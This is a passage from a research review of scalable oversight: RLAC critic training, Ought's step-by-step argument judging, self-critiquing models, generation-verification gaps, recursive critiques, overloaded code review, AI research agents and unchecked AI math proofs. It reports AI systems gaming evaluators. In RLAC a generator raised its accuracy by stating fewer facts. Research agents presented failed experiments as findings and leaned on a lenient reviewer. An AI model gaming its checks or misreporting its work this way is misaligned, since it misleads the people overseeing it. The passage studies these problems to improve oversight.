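These protocols exist mainly as theorems. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a simpler setup that closely resembles the plan-and-weakness game. A generator writes an answer, a critic names one likely flaw in it, and an outside validator checks whether the critic is right. If so, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models keep learning, so the critic can adapt as the generator's answers change.

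Let R(a, c) be 1 if answer a satisfies requirement c, and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is correct only if it meets every requirement, which is the same as saying that

the smallest value of R(a, c) over all c = 1.

The critic's job is to find the requirement with the smallest value, so that the validator doesn't have to check them all.

One task was to write eight-sentence biographies, with Wikipedia as the standard. RLAC raised the share of stated facts that were correct from 65.3% to 88.9% for Qwen3-8B. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7%, but it needed about 439,000 checks, compared with RLAC's 77,000. Training with a conventional reward model reached 72.3%. RLAC's accuracy fell slightly in the first rounds because the critic hadn't yet learned to find real errors.

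On programming problems, the critic proposed test cases. RLAC raised the average score over several benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2 for one model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another. Training against a large set of ready-made tests gave 52.3 and 55.9. RLAC's improvement over that method is modest, but it ran 192,000 tests in training, while the other method ran 7.86 million.

In the most relevant experiment, the critic was frozen, and the share of its programming tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the generator adapted to it. The share stayed above 39% for a critic that kept training. The decline is a small-scale example of the selection problem, which continued training largely contained in this case.

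The frozen critic also gave a misleading result on biographies. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, it led to 82.5% accuracy, slightly better than the 81.7% with an adaptive critic, which kept learning. But the generator achieved this partly by including fewer facts. Its biographies had about 18 correct facts each, compared with nearly 20 before training and 22 with the adaptive critic. The accuracy score didn't measure how much information a biography contained, so a model could improve its score while becoming less informative.

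RLAC depends on its validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, accuracy was 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. The validator can check a date of birth against Wikipedia or run a program to see whether it passes a test. On the tasks for which Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, an assisted human would have to do the validator's job, and Wu and colleagues didn't test whether a person's verdicts would stay reliable when a model is trained against them.

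## What have experiments found about judging versus producing?

People and AI models usually judge answers somewhat better than they produce them, but the advantage varies with the task and sometimes disappears. Most experiments compare an unaided judge with an unaided producer, which is relevant to the assumption by Leike and colleagues that evaluating is often easier than producing. Few experiments have tested whether a judge becomes more reliable with help from assistants or when the evaluation is split up, and the most direct test dates from 2020.

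### One step of an argument at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports trials of decomposed evaluation in which no judge saw a whole argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false, and argued for it in either case, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

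Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some judges decided whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others decided whether the subclaims would establish the main claim if they were true. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed, which is hard on true claims. The arguments had about four steps on average. If judges independently passed each sound step 90% of the time, they would accept only

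0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

of the true claims.

Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When the arguments had subclaims, Ought accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones at its best settings. That is 34 correct verdicts out of 49, or 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. But Ought chose these settings after seeing the data. At least four people judged each step and their estimates varied widely, so the verdict depended on which estimate Ought used and how high it required that estimate to be. Two other settings gave 59% and 55%. Simpler arguments, with quotations directly under the main claim, reached 65% at their best, and the results don't show whether the extra layer of subclaims helped.

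The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None of them established that the reviewer was excited about the politics, and in fact the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked this gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because no quotation from the review can show that a piece of evidence is missing. Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted in one setting, and in eight of them the judges had missed a gap of this kind.

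Some true claims failed for the opposite reason. A reviewer may convey that a film is good through the tone of a whole paragraph, even though no single sentence would persuade someone on its own. OpenAI's book summariser had the same problem with the invitation to dance in *Pride and Prejudice*.

These trials are weak evidence for decomposed evaluation. Judges who saw only fragments detected some false claims, even though an expert had argued for each one. But the claims came from Ought's own staff, who knew the experiment's purpose and chose claims that suited arguments of this size. The reviews were also only about a page long, so anyone could have checked a claim by reading the whole review. The trials therefore measure how well people judge from fragments, but not whether fragments let them judge claims they otherwise couldn't.

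### Finding flaws and explaining them

A critic who can write sentences, not just quote them, could have pointed out the gap in the argument about China. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI gave judges critics of this kind in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to summarise one aspect of a passage and to critique such summaries. In one example, a model was asked about the setting of a story and answered that it took place in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

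People then looked for flaws in three kinds of summaries: those written by a model, those written honestly by people, and those written by people to mislead, which each had a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Judges who also saw eight critiques from the model reported about 50% more flaws than those who worked without them.

Judges found 45% of the flaws planted in the misleading summaries with the model's help and 27% without it, with a standard error of five percentage points on each figure. Planted flaws provide the best test because a judge who sees more critiques might accept more bad ones. The people who wrote the misleading summaries considered 71% of the critiques valid when judges had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra critiques were about as good as the others. For ordinary summaries by the model, help raised the share in which judges found a flaw from 54% to 78% and lowered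 their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

This experiment directly tests assisted evaluation at one level of the chain that recursive reward modelling would need. The result is encouraging, though the judges still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task also left little room for help, since people could judge a summary in about ten minutes. And the models had been trained only to imitate people, not to write summaries that would get past a judge, which is when a critic would matter most.

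Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model can explain the flaws it detects. An assistant may be able to tell a bad answer from a good one, but this is of limited use to a judge who has to take its word for it. They therefore measured three abilities on one scale:

- G, for generating, is the average quality of the model's answers.
- D, for discriminating, is the average quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to have a flaw.
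- C, for critiquing, is the average quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, and keeps the answer whose critique a person considers less serious.

If D is higher than G, the model judges its own answers well enough to improve on them. If D is higher than C, the model detects differences in quality that its critiques don't convey.

D was higher than G on every task that the models could do at all, and C was usually higher than G too. D was higher than C for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle in which the model has to make a list of conditions true at once. C was higher than D for adding six-digit numbers and for questions about a text, perhaps because flaws in these answers are easy to state, for example by naming the wrong digit in a sum.

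Model size had mixed effects. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. People found nothing wrong with over 30% of the best model's summaries, compared with less than 15% of the worst model's. Models' ability to criticise their own work improved even faster with size, which is encouraging for assisted evaluation. But on summaries, the difference between D and C stayed about the same across model sizes. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express as critiques. A less worrying explanation for part of this difference is that a model may recognise the style of a person who tends to write poor summaries, and mark down an answer in that style without noticing a particular flaw.

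### Two meanings of the generation-verification gap

Researchers now usually call the difference between judging and producing the generation-verification gap, but they use the name for two quantities. Better judging increases one and decreases the other.

Suppose a model solves 20% of problems on its first attempt, and each further attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. If it makes K attempts at every problem, the share with at least one correct attempt is

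Pass@K = 1 − (1 − 0.2)ᴷ,

which is about 89% for ten attempts. A verifier now looks at the ten attempts and picks one, and it picks a correct one for 60% of the problems. Judging has improved on the model's first attempt by 40 percentage points, and this is the gap in the sense that Saunders and colleagues measured as D minus G. But for another 29% of the problems, the model found a correct answer and the verifier failed to pick it. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* uses the name for this second quantity. In the terms of the earlier comparison, these answers are findable, but nobody has confirmed them.

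*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduces Weaver, a method that combines the scores of many imperfect verifiers to try to recover such answers. Weaver kept getting closer to Pass@K as the number of attempts grew, whereas other selection methods stopped improving after a few attempts. On average, Weaver outperformed them by 18.3%. Combining verifiers also allowed smaller models to match larger ones. This is evidence that several weak judges can replace a strong one, but each judge scores a complete answer, so the experiment doesn't test decomposed evaluation.

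On questions of fact, the first kind of gap may be absent. *The Future of Facts* cites an earlier study that found none for Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. The paper itself trained models on invented facts to control how often they saw each one, and the gap appeared reliably, but only within a certain range of exposure. A simple explanation is that a model that has hardly seen a fact can neither recall nor recognise it, one that has seen it often can do both, and one in between may recognise an answer it couldn't have produced. Qwen-2 would then have shown no gap because it had seen the facts in Natural Questions often enough, and the result wouldn't rule out a gap on other facts.

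Training can also close the gap between judging and producing. *The Future of Facts* describes one theory, in which a model that repeatedly learns from its own best answers gets better at producing them, until it produces as well as it judges and can learn nothing more from its own unaided judgement. Recursive reward modelling is meant to avoid this limit by adding assistants, so we can't use measurements of an unaided model to determine how much the method would improve it.

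*The Future of Facts* also cites cases in which models appear to produce better than they judge, though on a different kind of task. The size and even the sign of the gap therefore depend on the task and on what the model has already learned. Model size alone doesn't reliably predict the gap. For summaries, Saunders and colleagues thought that the gaps between discrimination and generation and between critique and generation might be growing slightly with scale, but on their four artificial tasks they found no consistent trend in the gap between discrimination and critique.

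### Judging a critique instead of an answer

Recursive reward modelling requires that a person can judge an answer with a critic's help. To go beyond one level, it also requires that the critic is easier to judge than the answer, and that the critic's critic is easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 graduates and questions from Chinese exams in mathematics, English, Chinese and reasoning.

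Two people answered a multiple-choice question and wrote out their reasoning. Another person read both answers, assessed the reasoning and gave their own answer. Wen and colleagues call this a critique, although it didn't have to identify a specific flaw. The next person read two critiques and the original answers, then also gave an answer. On the mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for first answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques.

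Much of that rise would have happened without critiques, because the last person could draw on the work of four others. Wen and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each critique of critiques with a majority vote among five separate answers, which takes about the same effort. In mathematics, the vote was right 82% of the time, nine percentage points below the critiques of critiques. In the other four exams, the critiques' advantage was between two and five points. Each exam had 64 questions, so one question is worth about 1.6 points.

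A harder test of the recursive claim is whether people gain more from judging critiques than from voting on a few more ordinary critiques. They gained four points in mathematics but almost nothing in the English and Chinese exams. The work did become quicker, though. In the Chinese exam, a first answer took 18 minutes on average, while a critique of critiques took 10 despite requiring more reading.

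Wen and colleagues then had people judge the work of two AI models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, on harder questions that the models answered better than the people did. At the highest level, the model wrote answers, critiques and critiques of critiques before the person gave a verdict. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Exam and model | Person alone | AI alone | Person judging AI answers | Person judging AI critiques | Person judging AI critiques of critiques |
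|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 44 | 46 | 53 | 56 | 55 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 44 | 63 | 69 | 70 | 66 |
| English, 7B | 34 | 52 | 59 | 67 | 64 |
| English, 72B | 34 | 66 | 67 | 64 | 72 |

People who judged the AI's answers did much better than people who worked alone, and in every row they also did better than the AI. This supports the idea that a person can supervise a somewhat stronger model. The evidence for recursion is much weaker. Moving from answers to critiques raised the scores in the first three rows by two, one and five correct questions, and lowered the score in the last row by two. The next level lowered the first three scores and raised the last. With so few questions, most of these changes could easily be due to chance.

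The choice of questions also made the job easier. Wen and colleagues removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. People therefore never faced the questions that the model reliably gets wrong, which are the ones where a supervisor is needed most.

The AI models were poor judges of their own work. On questions it often got wrong, Qwen2.5-14B received two of its own answers and had to give a verdict. It gave the right answer 98% of the time when both were right, 56% when only one was right (barely better than chance), and 1% when both were wrong. It was mostly repeating whatever the two answers had in common. These models were far weaker than the ones available in 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do as a critic.

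The experiments with people test a form of assisted evaluation, but the higher levels don't divide the judging into smaller pieces. Each person receives everything the lower levels produced, so the amount to read grows with every level. In recursive reward modelling, by contrast, each assistant's task is supposed to be narrower than the last.

### Code reviewers who ran out of time

Participants in these experiments had up to 20 minutes per question. In ordinary work, people have to find time to judge, and AI has made this harder by speeding up production. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which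 colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

When the company reached its goal after ten months, the number of pull requests was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, about half were approved without a comment. The share that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

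A shortage of reviewing time and a harder reviewing task can both lead to shallower reviews, but more reviewers would solve only the first problem. The figures point mainly to a shortage. The number of pull requests with a written comment changed by a factor of about

3.1 × 0.21 / 0.39 ≈ 1.7,

while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5. On average each reviewer was therefore commenting on slightly more pull requests than before. He and colleagues report a similar pattern for the median reviewer, who kept commenting on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. People were reviewing as much as they used to, and the company was producing far more for them to review.

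Reviewing may also have become harder. The typical AI-written pull request was 66 lines long, compared with 41. Even when He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval and drew about 9% more comments. He and colleagues attribute the delay to the backlog. But a backlog should delay all pull requests in a given month, so the AI-written code may also have been more complex or harder to follow, though it didn't need more rounds of revision.

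The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes than before, and people who submitted AI-written changes were no more likely to follow them with a fix than with a new feature. These results make a sudden drop in quality unlikely. They don't rule out flaws that nobody has noticed yet, and shallower reviews would leave more of those.

Nobody measured whether the automated reviews found real flaws or helped people find them, so the study doesn't test assisted evaluation. At this company, these reviews often replaced a human review. In recursive reward modelling, an assistant is supposed to help the person who gives the verdict, but when that person has no time, it is tempting to let the assistant give it.

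### Research graded by people who knew the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI-written papers judged by reviewers with enough time and expertise. They took the main questions from two then-unpublished research papers and gave them to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and further computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had worked on the same questions for months, then graded the results as if for a leading conference.

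Both papers clearly failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they had abandoned their most interesting ideas after small experiments and presented the failures as findings. One of them tested a few signals for detecting a change in a model's data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Another run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems.

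The AI reviewers had noticed many of these faults. Throughout the project, each agent could send its draft to a copy of the model that saw only the paper and a review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It made nearly the same objection as Nguyen, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't establish that nothing better exists. The agents needed a new approach, but they responded by adding qualifications to the text. The reviews had listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important.

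Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that AI models can judge research better than they can produce it. They add that they can't establish how accurate the AI reviews were. This is a serious limitation because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Showing that the model can judge research would require testing it on good papers too. There is also some evidence against their interpretation. The model's reviews mostly recommended a "weak reject", which was too generous, and one outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents then gave that favourable review too much weight in their final reports. An agent that learned from such reviews could earn reward by writing for the most lenient reviewer.

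The human verdicts show that evaluating open-ended research is possible, at least for these judges. The judges were confident, and their main objections were specific enough for others to check. In the NeurIPS trial, each of two committees would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, so ordinary reviewers might have been less reliable. But these judges had an advantage because they had already worked out their own answers. Their success is therefore poor evidence that people can judge research they couldn't do themselves, and no evidence about decomposed evaluation, because each of them judged a whole paper. They also knew that an AI had written the paper, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Careful grading took days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

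### Proofs that a computer has checked and proofs that it hasn't

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

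OpenAI also released Lean versions of many of the proofs, which a computer can check. For these, the length and persuasiveness of the proof matter very little. A mathematician still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one the manuscript claims to prove, but this usually means reading a few definitions and one statement rather than the whole argument.

Experts need to check the other manuscripts, and OpenAI has said that some could contain errors. International Business Times, in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, notes that mathematicians typically take months or years to accept a major result. An independent panel that OpenAI consulted about the release has reportedly not endorsed the findings. OpenAI faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale in February, when it published attempts at ten research-level problems and wrote in *Our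 First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such cases "is hard to establish without expert review".

No source gives the share of manuscripts without a Lean version. But suppose it were half, and an expert needed two months for each. Checking them all would take

361 × 2 = 722 months,

or about 60 years of one person's work. This is a shortage of reviewing time, and it doesn't mean that checking these proofs is harder than finding them. Some of the questions had been open for decades, so people had already spent far more effort on failed attempts to answer them than they would need to check an answer. For a person, judging can be much easier than producing and still take far longer than a machine takes to produce.

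To train a model, people only have to judge a sample of the proofs, but they have to judge it correctly. OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough out of thousands of attempts, so any errors left in the unformalised manuscripts may be well hidden.

The Lean versions come closest to the goal of decomposed evaluation. A program splits the check into steps small enough to check with a fixed rule, and it accepts the proof only if every step passes. Ought's trials also required every step to pass. That standard works in Lean because the program applies its rules consistently, whereas Ought's judges often disagreed about whether a given step was sound.
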